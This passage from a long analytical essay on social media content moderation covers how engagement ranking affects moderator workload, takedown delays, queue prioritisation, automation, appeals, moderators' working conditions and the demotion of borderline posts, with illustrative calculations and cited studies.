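The fifth premise is that a second system must correct what ranking selects, and that the ranking affects how much work this takes. Ranking could add to that work in two ways. It affects how many views each violating post gets, and so how soon moderators must find it. It also gives creators a reason to make more posts near or over the limit, which can increase the number of violating posts.

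### How many decisions

This example uses illustrative figures for a platform that receives 100 million posts a day, 0.5% of which break the rules. Its classifier flags 90% of the violating posts and wrongly flags 1% of the posts that follow the rules. Moderators review every flag, and each makes 800 decisions a day. The second column of figures shows what happens if creators respond to the ranking by making twice as many violating posts.

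| Per day | 0.5% violating | 1% violating |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts flagged | 450,000 | 900,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 995,000 | 990,000 |
| Total flags | 1,445,000 | 1,890,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 48% |
| Moderators needed | 1,806 | 2,363 |
| Violating posts missed | 50,000 | 100,000 |

Doubling the number of violating posts increases the number of moderators needed by only 31%, because most of the original flags were on harmless posts, and the number of these mistaken flags hardly changes. With a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts, the platform would need 687 moderators at first and 1,249 after the doubling, an increase of 82%. Better classifiers therefore reduce the total work but make it depend more on what creators upload.

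The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, began studying the company's treatment of prominent users in 2021. Meta told the Board at the time that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The Board pointed out that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. Software handles much of this work, so the figure doesn't show how many people Meta needs.

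A firm could misread such an increase in violations as progress. Moderation teams track the percentage of completed reviews that lead to action. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the professional association TSPA, calls this the action rate and says that keeping it high is often desirable. If moderators made no errors, the action rate here would rise from 31% to 48% while the number of missed violations doubled.

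Ranking affects the numbers in the table because views create moderation work beyond a classifier's single check of each upload. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator that Facebook built to plan its human review. In Facebook's system, every user report can create a new review job, even if another user has already reported the same post. If one viewer in 10,000 reports a violating video, 20,000 views will produce two reports and two million views will produce 200, though software can merge most of the duplicates. Popularity alone can also trigger a review, and one use of the simulator was to test rules that sent posts to moderators partly based on their views.

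Even a small increase in work can cause long delays when moderators are already busy. In an example from Makhijani and colleagues, Facebook considers moving one queue to another site, which would raise the workload from 1,601 hours to 1,653, with 1,660 hours of moderator time available. This increase of about 3% would raise the average time from a job's arrival to a decision about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343.

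### How quickly posts must come down

Removing a post has little effect on exposure if most of its audience has already seen it. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, measured how often this happened on Facebook. They searched daily records of public posts from 2,551 pages run by American news publishers and influencers for posts that had disappeared.

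Between 14 December 2020 and 3 January 2021, these pages published 1.35 million posts, and 3,843 of them disappeared, half within 21 hours. But 90% of all engagement with posts came in the first 30 hours. To estimate the engagement each removal prevented, the researchers added up what surviving posts from the same page received, on average, after the age at which the post was removed. By this estimate, removals prevented 21.2% of the engagement that the removed posts would otherwise have received.

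An exponential curve reproduces this result. Suppose the rate of engagement with a post decays exponentially, and 90% of the total arrives within 30 hours. The share still to come after *t* hours is then 10^(−*t*/30), which is 20% at 21 hours. If the feed spread the same posts half as fast, reaching 90% would take 60 hours, and removing a post at 21 hours would prevent 45% of its engagement. At the original speed, moderators would have to remove posts within ten and a half hours to prevent that much. On this curve, halving the speed at which posts spread prevents the same share of engagement as halving the time moderators take to remove them.

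Only 61 of the removed posts went viral, but they received 44.8% of all engagement with removed posts. In the hour before their median removal time, viral posts gained an average of 1,583 engagements each, compared with 7.5 for other posts. Yet the median viral post stayed up for 24 hours, three hours longer than the median for all removed posts.

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook announced changes to its rules, and on 12 January it began removing older posts. Removals made more than 30 hours after posting prevented only 0.6% of the expected engagement. In a report that counts removals, these would count as much as removals made in the first minute.

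The study's data left out posts that Facebook blocked before publication and many that came down within hours, so it probably overstates the typical delay. Some page owners also deleted their own posts, such as a charity for missing children that took down its appeals when the children were found. The study may also understate the delay for some posts, because a post could have stayed up for as much as a day after its last appearance in the records. In that case, its removal prevented less than estimated.

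A later study, *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025), gave similar results. It examined English, Ukrainian and Russian posts from news providers and found that removals prevented 24–30% of predicted engagement. In a summary from Northeastern University (2025), Edelson argues that moderation has to work as fast as the algorithm that recommends posts.

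Neither study compared Facebook's feed with an unranked one. Posts in a chronological feed also get most of their views early, because newer posts push them down. Ranking may therefore affect the moderation task more by giving a few posts very large audiences than by making views come early.

### Takedown delays on five platforms

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to submit records of their moderation decisions to a public EU database. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the time from posting to removal in the 2024 records where five platforms gave illegality as the reason.

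| Platform | Records | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

The expected delay is the average time an illegal post stays up, assuming its chance of removal is the same every day. That chance is about 15% a day for a six-day delay and about 0.3% a day for a 286-day delay. Some posts stayed up much longer than this assumption predicts, so the true averages are probably higher.

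The platforms were removing different kinds of content. About 92% of YouTube's records concern copyright, for which the expected delay was 276 days. For hate speech, the expected delay was 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. A ranking of the five platforms by overall delay is therefore a poor guide to how fast each deals with the same offence.

Most of the delay probably comes before anyone at the platform knows about the post. Truong and colleagues note that platforms report a median of under 24 hours between a notification and their response. Legal deadlines, such as Germany's former 24-hour limit for obviously illegal posts, start at the notification, so they don't shorten the time before it. These deadlines may also push moderators into hasty decisions.

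To estimate how much delay in removing illegal posts matters, Truong and colleagues simulated about 10,000 users connected by a follower network taken from Twitter. The simulated users wrote posts or reshared what appeared in their feeds, favoring appealing, recent and popular posts. The simulation removed illegal posts at random, at a rate set to produce a chosen average delay. The researchers compared the results with a simulation that had no removals.

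When the expected delay was below nine hours, removal cut the share of illegal content in users' feeds, its views and the number of people it reached by about 95–100%. With a delay of one day, views and reach fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal had almost no effect on the share of illegal content in feeds. TikTok's and Facebook's delays are short enough for removal to help somewhat, while those of Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are too long for removal to make a significant difference.

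The 60% is much higher than the 21% that Goldstein and colleagues estimated, although the delays are similar. The simulation removes posts at random times, which may explain part of the difference. When the expected delay is one day, it removes about 22% of illegal posts in the first six hours, which also prevents their later reshares.

The model leaves out recommendations from accounts that users do not follow. That is a serious omission for TikTok and YouTube, where a Twitter follower network is a poor guide to how videos spread. The model also assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones. If they are more appealing, delays do more harm than it predicts. Platforms classify over 99% of the posts they act against as breaches of their own terms, so the records used here cover only a small and perhaps unusual part of moderation. The simulation is better evidence that the first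 hours matter than that removal is useless on any particular platform.

### Which posts moderators see first

A platform with more flags than its moderators can handle has to choose what to review first. Facebook once reviewed reports in chronological order. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes how the company began ordering them by virality, severity and the likelihood of a violation instead. Meta still lists these three factors, and says moderators used to spend most of their time on user reports, many of which involved minor violations or none at all.

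Makhijani and colleagues define the value of a review as the bad experiences it prevents relative to the effort it takes. A simple version multiplies a post's predicted views by its severity and divides by the review time. Suppose an image has 1,000 predicted views and takes ten seconds to review, while an equally severe video has 20,000 and takes five minutes. The image has 100 predicted views per second of review time and the video has about 67, so the image goes first.

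*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of ordering a queue. LinkedIn has used only the probability of a violation to order posts. Meta has multiplied that probability by the views in the last period, and its researchers have also considered multiplying it by the predicted remaining views. Each method would put a different one of these invented posts first.

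| Post | Probability of violation | × views in last hour | × predicted remaining views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive comment | **0.9** | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.9 × 200 = 180 |
| Popular stunt video | 0.3 | **0.3 × 2,000 = 600** | 0.3 × 3,000 = 900 |
| New video | 0.2 | 0.2 × 500 = 100 | **0.2 × 20,000 = 4,000** |

Predicted remaining views can be misleading. The new video's 20,000 might be an average of a 10% chance of 200,000 views and a 90% chance of none. If so, moderators would do better to wait and see whether it takes off. Gocmen and colleagues therefore cap how many future views their formula can count. With a cap of 10,000, the new video's expected future views fall to 1,000, which is 10% of 10,000. The formula also counts views in the last period, so the new video scores 0.2 × (500 + 1,000) = 300. If the stunt video's 3,000 future views are fairly certain, it scores 0.3 × (2,000 + 3,000)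 = 1,500, so moderators review it first.

The researchers, two of whom work at Meta, tested this on the viewing histories of 14,041 YouTube videos, with enough moderators to review between 1% and 20% of the queue. The capped formula reduced violating views by at least 3.6% compared with the two methods that use views, and matched their results with 11–20% fewer moderator hours. However, the researchers assigned the probabilities of violation at random, so risky videos in the test were no more popular than safe ones, which is unrealistic if the second premise is right.

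When a moderation queue is ordered by views, the ranking system affects which posts moderators handle first. If engineers change the ranking weights, different posts spread and move to the front of the queue, even if the uploads and the rules stay the same.

Concentrated audiences can also make moderation easier. Suppose 1,000 violating posts would receive 100,000 views in total. If each post would get 100 views, moderators must stop 500 posts to prevent half of the views. If ranking would give ten of the posts 5,000 views each, stopping those ten prevents just as many. Ranking can therefore make the work more urgent while reducing the number of decisions needed to reach a given prevalence, as long as moderators find the posts that would get the most views in time.

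Posts with small audiences may wait indefinitely for review. A humiliating photograph that only 40 classmates see can do great harm, but a queue ordered by views will put it near the bottom unless its severity score is very high. People whose posts Meta has wrongly removed face a similar problem. The Oversight Board describes an Urdu post that Meta took down even though the company's rules allow reporting on terrorist organisations. The post entered a queue for correcting mistakes, but Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers for that queue and did not consider the post a high priority. Nobody reviewed it again until the Board took up the case.

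### Slowing posts until someone checks them

Platforms can also give moderators more time by slowing the spread of posts. Goldstein and colleagues suggest recommending all new posts more gradually, or having people review the few that software expects to go viral before they reach a large audience. Truong and colleagues suggest reducing the visibility of possibly illegal posts while moderators assess them. In June 2025, Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, proposed that platforms should not recommend posts that show signs of being illegal until someone has reviewed them, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

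On the illustrative platform, holding back every flagged post would delay 995,000 harmless posts a day. Holding back only those about to go viral would delay far fewer. On Facebook, viral posts made up about 1.6% of removed posts but received nearly half of the engagement with them. If the same share of flagged posts went viral on the illustrative platform, it would hold about 23,000, which 29 moderators could review in a day.

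That calculation assumes that the platform can predict which posts will go viral. In simulations by Gocmen and colleagues, a version of their method that knew each video's future views did far better than the one that had to predict them. A platform could avoid prediction by letting a flagged post collect a few thousand views and then not recommending it again until a moderator has checked it.

Even then, about seven in ten of the held posts would be harmless if flags on viral posts were as inaccurate as other flags. A delay of a few hours matters little for a cooking video but could ruin a news report. Holding flagged posts also does nothing about the 50,000 violating posts that the classifier misses each day. Slowing every post would cover those too, but it would also delay urgent information.

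### Moderation without engagement ranking

Services that do not rank by engagement also need moderators, partly because people insult each other in replies and private messages that no recommender has promoted. Goldstein and colleagues note that nearly all services, even 8kun, a message board known for extreme material, have rules about what they will host.

Forums also have review queues. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) surveyed Reddit's volunteer moderators about how they handle reported and automatically filtered posts. Some start with the most serious, while others go from oldest to newest. One moderator said that all that mattered was clearing the whole queue and that "the order is irrelevant". That is possible in a community small enough for its moderators to review everything. Reddit is an imperfect example of an unranked service, however, because users' votes help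 decide which posts people see.

The fifth premise, however, concerns only the work that ranking adds. In the illustrative calculation, if ranking doubled the violating share, it would account for 557 of the 2,363 moderators, or 24%. That percentage is well below half, even though ranking caused half of the violations, because 1,250 moderators would be needed to review the classifier's mistakes even if nobody uploaded a violating post.

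The kinds of posts platforms remove also suggest that ranking creates only part of the moderation work. Northeastern University reports that most of the Facebook posts removed in the 2025 study were spam of some kind, much of which people would post however the feed was ordered. However, Edelson includes clickbait among the main targets of moderation, and engagement ranking gives people a strong reason to produce it.

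### Estimating ranking's share

A useful way to define ranking's share of the moderation work is to compare how much work a platform would need to reach the same result with and without ranking. If a platform needs 2,400 moderators to keep prevalence at 0.1% with its current ranking, and would need 1,800 for the same prevalence with a chronological feed, ranking accounts for a quarter of the work. The share could be negative if ranking concentrates audiences on fewer posts and this makes violating posts easier to catch.

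Prevalence suits this comparison because it counts views of posts that nobody detected or reported, as well as views that came before a slow removal, as Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains. A target for the number of removals would miss both kinds of views.

The effect on views is the easier part to estimate. Comparing unfiltered ranked and chronological selections of the same posts would show how many views violating posts get under each. A platform could then run both patterns of views through a simulator such as Facebook's, with uploads held constant, to find how many moderators each requires.

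Estimating how creators respond requires a larger experiment. A platform would have to change the ranking across whole countries or language communities and wait for creators to adapt. Moderators would then label random samples of uploads, regardless of views. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.5% and 0.6% violating, they would need about 86,000 posts from each group. At 800 decisions a day, one moderator could label a group's posts in about 107 days, a small load for a company with thousands of moderators. The harder problem is that countries differ in many other ways, so the platform would need several in each group.

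Only the companies can do this. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that platforms can see everything on their services and can sample and judge posts themselves, whereas outsiders have to piece together unreliable measures. Public figures on removals and delays reflect the combined effect of ranking, creators and moderation, so we can't tell from them how many moderators a different feed would have required.

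## The people and classifiers that moderate

TikTok had 3,738 human moderators covering the European Union in the first half of 2026, about one for every 50,000 monthly users. In those six months the company removed about 104 million items there, and software made 94.1% of the removals without human review, according to Social Media Today.

### How firms divide the work

The simplest automatic check is matching. Software reduces an image or video to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of material that moderators have already identified, such as child abuse images. Matching catches copies, including resized ones, but it can't recognise a new video. Classifiers can assess new posts, and so can a large language model that is given the written rule and asked whether a post breaks it.

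People handle posts that the software cannot settle, along with many user reports and appeals. Many moderators work for contractors, such as the Canadian company Telus, which has supplied moderators to TikTok and Meta. Platforms also employ specialists. When TikTok planned cuts in Dublin, a union said the staff at risk included people who write the rules, experts on particular countries and languages, and people who deal with child abuse, violent extremism and self-harm (Dan Israel, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, 2026).

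RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) points out that the AI models that filter posts learn from moderators' decisions. A firm whose moderators review fewer posts therefore produces less new training data.

### What the removal figures count

TikTok removes about 0.5% of uploaded videos. It removed 184 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online, so users must upload roughly 400 million a day, far too many for people to check. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives the worldwide figures for the previous quarter.

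| TikTok, worldwide | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 175.3 million | 184.0 million |
| Removed by automation | 152.6 million (87.0%) | 178.0 million (96.7%) |
| Other removals | 22.7 million | 6.0 million |
| Later reinstated | 8.4 million (4.8%) | 8.8 million (4.8%) |

*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that software made more than 97% of TikTok's removals in the second quarter of 2026. Removals not made by software fell by almost 75% in one quarter, a drop so abrupt that TikTok may also have changed how it classifies removals.

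That 97% is a share of removals, not of all moderation work, so it excludes decisions to leave a video up. In the EU, removals that involved human review came to about 6 million in the first half of 2026, or around 13 per moderator per working day. A moderator quoted in IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* described handling 700 to 1,000 cases a shift. If TikTok's European moderators worked at even a tenth of that pace, about four-fifths of their decisions would be something other than removals.

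Changes in how platforms count removals can also look like changes in what people post. TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of 2025. The total for the second half was 112 million, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, but that figure included comments for the first time, as well as advertisements and shop listings. Much of the fourfold rise probably comes from the wider definition.

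Companies define automation differently. TikTok's automated share of EU removals covers those that software completed alone. YouTube's software usually only flags videos, so people could still review many of them even if software detected a high share.

### Appeals and error rates

TikTok reported that its moderation in the EU was 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025. For the second half, it reported that 97.6% of automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate. The implied error rate tripled from 0.8% to 2.4%, but the later figure covers only automated decisions, and the EU introduced a standard reporting format between the two. An error rate of 2.4% means about 2.5 million wrong decisions in six months.

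The worldwide reinstatement rate stayed at 4.8% as automation expanded, which is mildly reassuring. But reinstatements are a poor measure of errors if few people contest removals, and someone who loses a comment or a ten-second video may not bother to appeal.

The European Commission reports that EU users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems under the Digital Services Act, and that platforms have reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong.

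Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 80 of them by mistake. Forty of the 80 wronged authors appeal, as do 60 authors whose posts did break the rules. If moderators decide every appeal correctly, 40% of appeals succeed and the platform restores 4% of the removed posts, while the true error rate is 8%. The platform could estimate the error rate by re-reviewing a random sample of all its removals.

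A successful appeal can also come too late, whether software or a person made the mistake. Restoring an account after a rally does not give its organisers the audience they needed beforehand. In October 2026 Instagram shut down the account of the organisers of the "No Kings" protests around the time of their rallies before the US midterm elections. Meta's platforms also restricted Brazil's president and his supporters during an election there. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical problems. The Oversight Board called the incidents "recurring enforcement failures", according to Inforrm's *Global Freedom of Expression, Columbia University* (2026).

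### Quotas, pay and injury

Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton the job involved pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. A former Facebook moderator quoted by RMIT said users might quickly scroll past a disturbing video, but moderators have to watch it.

Moderators often have to watch quickly. The moderator with 700 to 1,000 cases a shift said this meant 7 to 12 seconds for each. The figures don't quite fit together, since 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take under three and a half hours. But even over a full eight-hour shift, 1,000 cases would leave only 29 seconds each. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) attributes this pressure partly to competition between contractors, who risk losing clients if they don't deliver high output on tight timelines.

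Moderators' pay can be low. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) reported that Telus employed an estimated 1,000 people in Turkey to review TikTok videos and paid them close to the national minimum wage on average. One of them, Berfin Sirin Tunc, told TIME that she earned a little over $4 an hour.

TBIJ interviewed 13 current and former moderators in Turkey, almost all of whom said the work had affected them. Several reported depression, stress or trouble sleeping. In Barcelona, a Belgian woman who had moderated TikTok for the contractor Majorel said she was still taking antidepressants two years after losing the job, according to La Brèche's *Face aux contenus traumatisants, les modérateurs de TikTok se rebiffent* (2026). OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency, lists anxiety, depression, burnout and emotional detachment among the risks, and describes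 symptoms comparable to post-traumatic stress disorder as frequent, particularly after repeated exposure to violent, hateful or sexually explicit material.

Interviews like these are good evidence that the work can injure people, but they don't reliably show how many. People who have suffered may be more willing to talk to a journalist, and some would have become ill in another job. Researchers could get a better estimate by following a whole group of new moderators from their first day and comparing them with workers who have similar pay and targets but don't see violent material.

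Some moderators have sought compensation through the courts. In 2020 Meta paid $52 million to settle with American moderators who had long-term mental health problems, according to TimesLIVE's *Big tech content moderators unite to tackle mental trauma* (2025), which also reports lawsuits against the company in Kenya and Ghana. The Kenyan dispute was still going on in November 2026, when Ngugi wrote in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) that it raised the question of who is accountable for such injuries. Outsourcing complicates the answer. In Barcelona, moderators who reviewed TikTok's videos are suing Majorel, owned by the French group TP since 2023.

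Unions have also drawn attention to deaths among moderators. Fairwork issued a statement after the 2025 death of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi, who moderated TikTok videos for Teleperformance in Kenya. In October 2026, UNI Global Union linked a moderator's death to an industry-wide crisis, in an account listed by the Ctrl-Alt-Speech podcast episode *Meta Had A Lotta Scams, Lotta Scams, Lotta Scams*. Individual deaths cannot establish how dangerous the job is in general, but UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* argues more broadly that moderators often lack basic protections that emergency responders and other workers exposed to trauma have.

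An alliance of moderators' unions has proposed eight protocols, including limits on exposure, realistic quotas, 24-hour counselling and living wages. Telus told BusinessWorld that it already complied with them, and Meta said it audits contractors to check that they provide the required support on site. Telus's claim is hard to reconcile with Tunc's account if $4 an hour is not a living wage in Turkey. An audit can confirm that a contractor employs counsellors, but moderators also need time away from their quotas to see them.

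### Job cuts at TikTok and Meta

TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024. By the first half of 2026 that number had fallen by 41%, despite a rise of 64 in the last six months of that period. The planned cuts in Ireland came afterwards.

| Employer | Place | Date | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Netherlands and Germany | Mid-2025 | 300 and 150 |
| TikTok | London | August 2025 | 300 |
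| Telus, working for Meta | Barcelona | 2025 | 2,062 |
| Meta | Whole company | Announced May 2026 | 8,000, including safety staff |
| TikTok | Ireland | Announced July 2026 | 667, mainly safety staff |

The table combines figures from Dan Israel's article, The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), and APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. The cuts in Ireland would remove 40% of TikTok's staff there, including teams that also oversee safety in the Middle East and Latin America.

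AI did not replace every moderator who lost a job. Telus said it cut the Barcelona jobs because its contract with Meta had ended. A minority union is suing both companies, alleging that the cuts were retaliation against the workers, more than half of whom had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin. The platforms are also moving some moderation to workers in countries where labour is cheaper.

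Meta's plans for automation are less clear than TikTok's. APC mentions reports from June 2026 that Meta intends to replace 90% of its moderation with AI. Meta's integrity report says only that the company is beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems after testing them for more accurate enforcement.

X's earlier cuts suggest that abuse can rise when a platform loses safety staff, though they aren't a clean test. The company dismissed much of its safety staff after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. According to APC, the Center for Countering Digital Hate then found that the use of derogatory terms for gay men had risen by 58%, and for transgender people by 62%. But X had also reinstated suspended accounts, which could have increased abuse even with a full safety team. Nor did it replace its staff with the AI models available in 2026.

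### Accuracy across languages and readers

High overall accuracy can hide very poor results in a small language. If software makes 1% of its decisions in one language and gets only 70% of those right, but gets 97.9% of the rest right, its overall accuracy is still 97.6%. To detect the problem, an outside tester would need fluent speakers to judge a random sample of posts in that language, including ones the software left alone.

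Some languages already had few human moderators. In 2024 TikTok had six for Estonian, eight for Croatian who also covered Serbian, and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish, Euronews (2024) reported. TikTok said it covered at least one official language of every EU country. That can be true without any Maltese or Irish speakers, because English is also an official language in Malta and Ireland. Software may be better than no reviewer at all, but with so few speakers on staff, TikTok is also less likely to notice the software's mistakes.

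Even fluent speakers disagree about what is harmful. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of language models that predicts whether a particular user would consider a sentence hateful. Some of the models act as specialists, for example in linguistics or psychology, and another combines their assessments. The system keeps separate thresholds for each user on dimensions such as insult and violence, and adjusts them as the user flags sentences. If a new user's threshold for violence is 0.5 and they flag a sentence that scores 0.2, the threshold falls to about 0.41, so the system hides more violent material from them.

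This personalised system was up to 32% more accurate than versions that ignored the user, which suggests that some apparent classifier errors are really disagreements between readers. Readers who only want to avoid certain posts could use personal filters, but deciding whether to remove a post for everyone still requires one rule and someone to interpret it.

### Why automation leaves work for people

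Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 posts a score of 0.3 or more, and 6,300 of them break the rules. The platform automatically removes posts that score above a threshold. Of the people whose posts it removes, half of those who followed the rules appeal, as do 5% of those who broke them.

| Removal threshold | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Violating posts left up | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
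| 0.9 | 1,900 | 100 | 4,400 | 145 |
| 0.7 | 3,500 | 500 | 2,800 | 425 |
| 0.5 | 4,700 | 1,300 | 1,600 | 885 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 2,800 more violating posts but wrongly removes 1,200 more harmless ones. If moderators check everything the software leaves up, as well as the appeals, the number of decisions they make falls 40%, from 8,145 to 4,885. However, 650 people lose a harmless post and never appeal, so part of the burden has moved from the company to its users.

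A better classifier would improve every row of this table and spare moderators from seeing many of the most obvious atrocities. But the remaining posts would tend to be the hardest to judge, so each decision might take longer even though there would be fewer of them.

People who post also adapt to the filter. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models users who gain attention by following a harmful trend but dislike departing from what they meant to say. In a simplified version, each post has a harm score, and a post that gets through the filter earns attention equal to its score. The user's payoff is that attention minus *d*²/4, where *d* is the number of points the post moves from the intended message. Without a filter, everyone exaggerates by two points, because a third would subtract more from the payoff than it added.

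Now suppose the platform blocks everything above 5. Someone who meant to post a 2 still posts a 4, but someone who meant to post a 4 and would like to post a 6 stops at 5. Someone who meant to post a 6 tones it down to 5. Someone who meant to post a 10 would have to give up 6.25 to gain 5, so they post the original and the filter blocks it. Everyone who meant to post anything from 3 to about 9.4 ends up at exactly 5.

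Ahmadi and colleagues think this crowding is useful because it means the filter restrains many people without silencing them. They recommend a threshold that many posts lie close to, since the platform blocks a lot of speech if the threshold is too strict and hardly anyone changes what they post if it is too lax. Finding the best compromise is computationally hard even for simple filters, so they propose a way to approximate it.

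In the model, however, the filter measures harm perfectly. If a real classifier were as likely to overestimate harm as to underestimate it, it would block about half of the posts exactly at the limit. People whose posts were blocked would have good grounds for appeal, since they had written them to comply. The more successfully a filter pushes people towards the limit, the more of these close cases moderators have to decide.

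Other users keep posting the same content but disguise it from the classifier. Ahmadi and colleagues note that people alter hashtags or obscure key words to hide what a post is about. If drug dealers start calling a pill by the name of a fruit, a classifier may treat their posts as harmless until someone who knows the code labels enough examples to retrain it.

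## Demoting posts that are allowed but unwanted

Borderline posts stay up even when moderators apply the rules well, so platforms that would rather not spread them demote them instead. For some subjects, demotion affects many more posts than removal does. *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning* (Gillespie, 2022) quotes a July 2021 statement in which Facebook reported that it had removed over 18 million pieces of Covid-19 misinformation, and had labelled and reduced the visibility of more than 167 million pieces that fact-checkers had debunked.

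### What counts as borderline

"Close to breaking the rules" needs a more precise definition before anyone can apply it. One possible definition is that a post is borderline under a rule if the rule allows it but would forbid a slightly more extreme version. The skateboard jump that risks only bruises qualifies, because the rule would forbid the same jump from a higher roof, where it would risk broken bones.

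A video can suggest that the moon landing was staged without making a false factual claim, by showing genuine photographs and asking why there are no stars in the sky. YouTube would probably class this video as borderline, since its evaluators consider whether a video is misleading as well as whether it is inaccurate. But the video doesn't fit the strict definition of borderline, because YouTube also allows videos that state outright that the landing was faked. YouTube demotes such videos mainly because it considers them bad information, rather than because they are close to breaking a rule.

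A suggestive dance fits the definition, since the same dance with less clothing would break most platforms' rules on nudity, but it is hard to measure how close a dance comes to breaking them. Meta once described borderline images as ones that focus on the bottom or cleavage of a person wearing very little. A dancer in a swimsuit filmed from across a room meets half of that description and a dancer in gym clothes filmed from close up meets the other half, so two careful reviewers could disagree about both.

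The definition works worst for a diary about recovering from self-harm. Adding a few details about methods could make it break the rules on many platforms, so it counts as borderline, even though it is meant to discourage self-harm. Demoting it might protect some viewers, but it would also hide encouragement from people who need it.

Gillespie objects that the word "borderline" places complicated behaviour on a single line from acceptable to unacceptable. These cases support the objection, because the moon video is nowhere near breaking any rule and the diary is close to breaking one for reasons unrelated to harm. Macdonald and Vaughan, legal scholars at Swansea University, similarly complain in *Moderating borderline content while respecting fundamental values* (2023) that platforms use the term for misinformation, gore, suggestive pictures and much else without saying what these have in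 common. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company did not determine what was borderline and relied on outside evaluators.

Vague definitions leave users unable to predict what a platform will penalise and give staff a lot of discretion. A fixed list of categories would be clearer but would miss new problems, while an open-ended list would bring the discretion back. Macdonald and Vaughan suggest a fixed list that platforms could extend only after consultation and independent review. This process would be slow, and Gillespie acknowledges that vagueness lets platforms act quickly against new problems and against people who design posts to get around a ban. A platform could keep most of that speed by demoting a new category immediately and publishing its definition within a month.

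### How large the penalty has to be

In a 2018 note, Zuckerberg proposed reducing the reach of posts as they get closer to breaking Facebook's rules, so that creators would have no reason to make such posts. In the passages that Social Media Today reproduces, he wrote that Facebook had already done this for photographs close to nudity and for offensive posts that fall short of hate speech.

Suppose 5% of the people who see a harmless post engage with it, while 10% engage with a post right at the limit of what the rules allow. If each post reaches 20,000 people, the harmless one collects 1,000 likes, comments and shares and the other collects 2,000. Facebook has to cut the second post's reach by more than half for it to get less engagement than the harmless one.

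The table shows how much engagement each post gets if the engagement rate rises steadily towards the limit and the penalty does too.

| Reach lost at the limit | Harmless post | Halfway to the limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 30% | 1,000 | 1,275 | 1,400 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,125 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 900 | 400 |

With a 50% penalty, creators do best with posts that go halfway to the limit. To make harmless posts the best choice everywhere, the platform must also penalise mildly provocative posts, cutting the reach of a post at the halfway point by more than a third.

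The real penalty would have to be larger, because engagement ranking gives engaging posts extra reach. If the post at the limit would have reached 40,000 people, Facebook has to cut its reach by more than three-quarters to bring it below 10,000. Outsiders can't tell whether Facebook's penalty was ever that large.

### How errors take reach from harmless posts

A platform can demote only the posts that its classifiers flag. Suppose it has a million posts, of which 40,000 are borderline and the rest are harmless. A classifier flags 80% of the borderline posts, or 32,000, and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones, or 28,800. Nearly half of the demoted posts are therefore harmless.

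If borderline posts would otherwise get 200 views each and harmless posts 100, and demotion cuts those views by 80%, the demoted harmless posts lose 2.3 million views and the demoted borderline posts lose 5.1 million. The 8,000 borderline posts that the classifier misses keep all 1.6 million of their views, more than the demoted borderline posts keep in total.

The mistakes also affect some creators more than others. If the classifier wrongly flags 3% of a creator's harmless posts, that creator loses about 2.4% of their reach. For a dance teacher, the error rate might be 20%, which would reduce their reach by 16%. Gillespie notes that some of the loudest complaints about hidden demotion have come from sex workers and other marginalised groups.

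The penalty is a weaker deterrent when the classifier misses posts. With an 80% penalty, a creator at the limit gets 400 likes, comments and shares if the classifier catches the post and 2,000 if it doesn't. A harmless post gets 976 on average, allowing for mistaken flags. Posts at the limit therefore still get more engagement on average than harmless ones unless the classifier catches at least 64% of them.

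### YouTube's 2019 reduction

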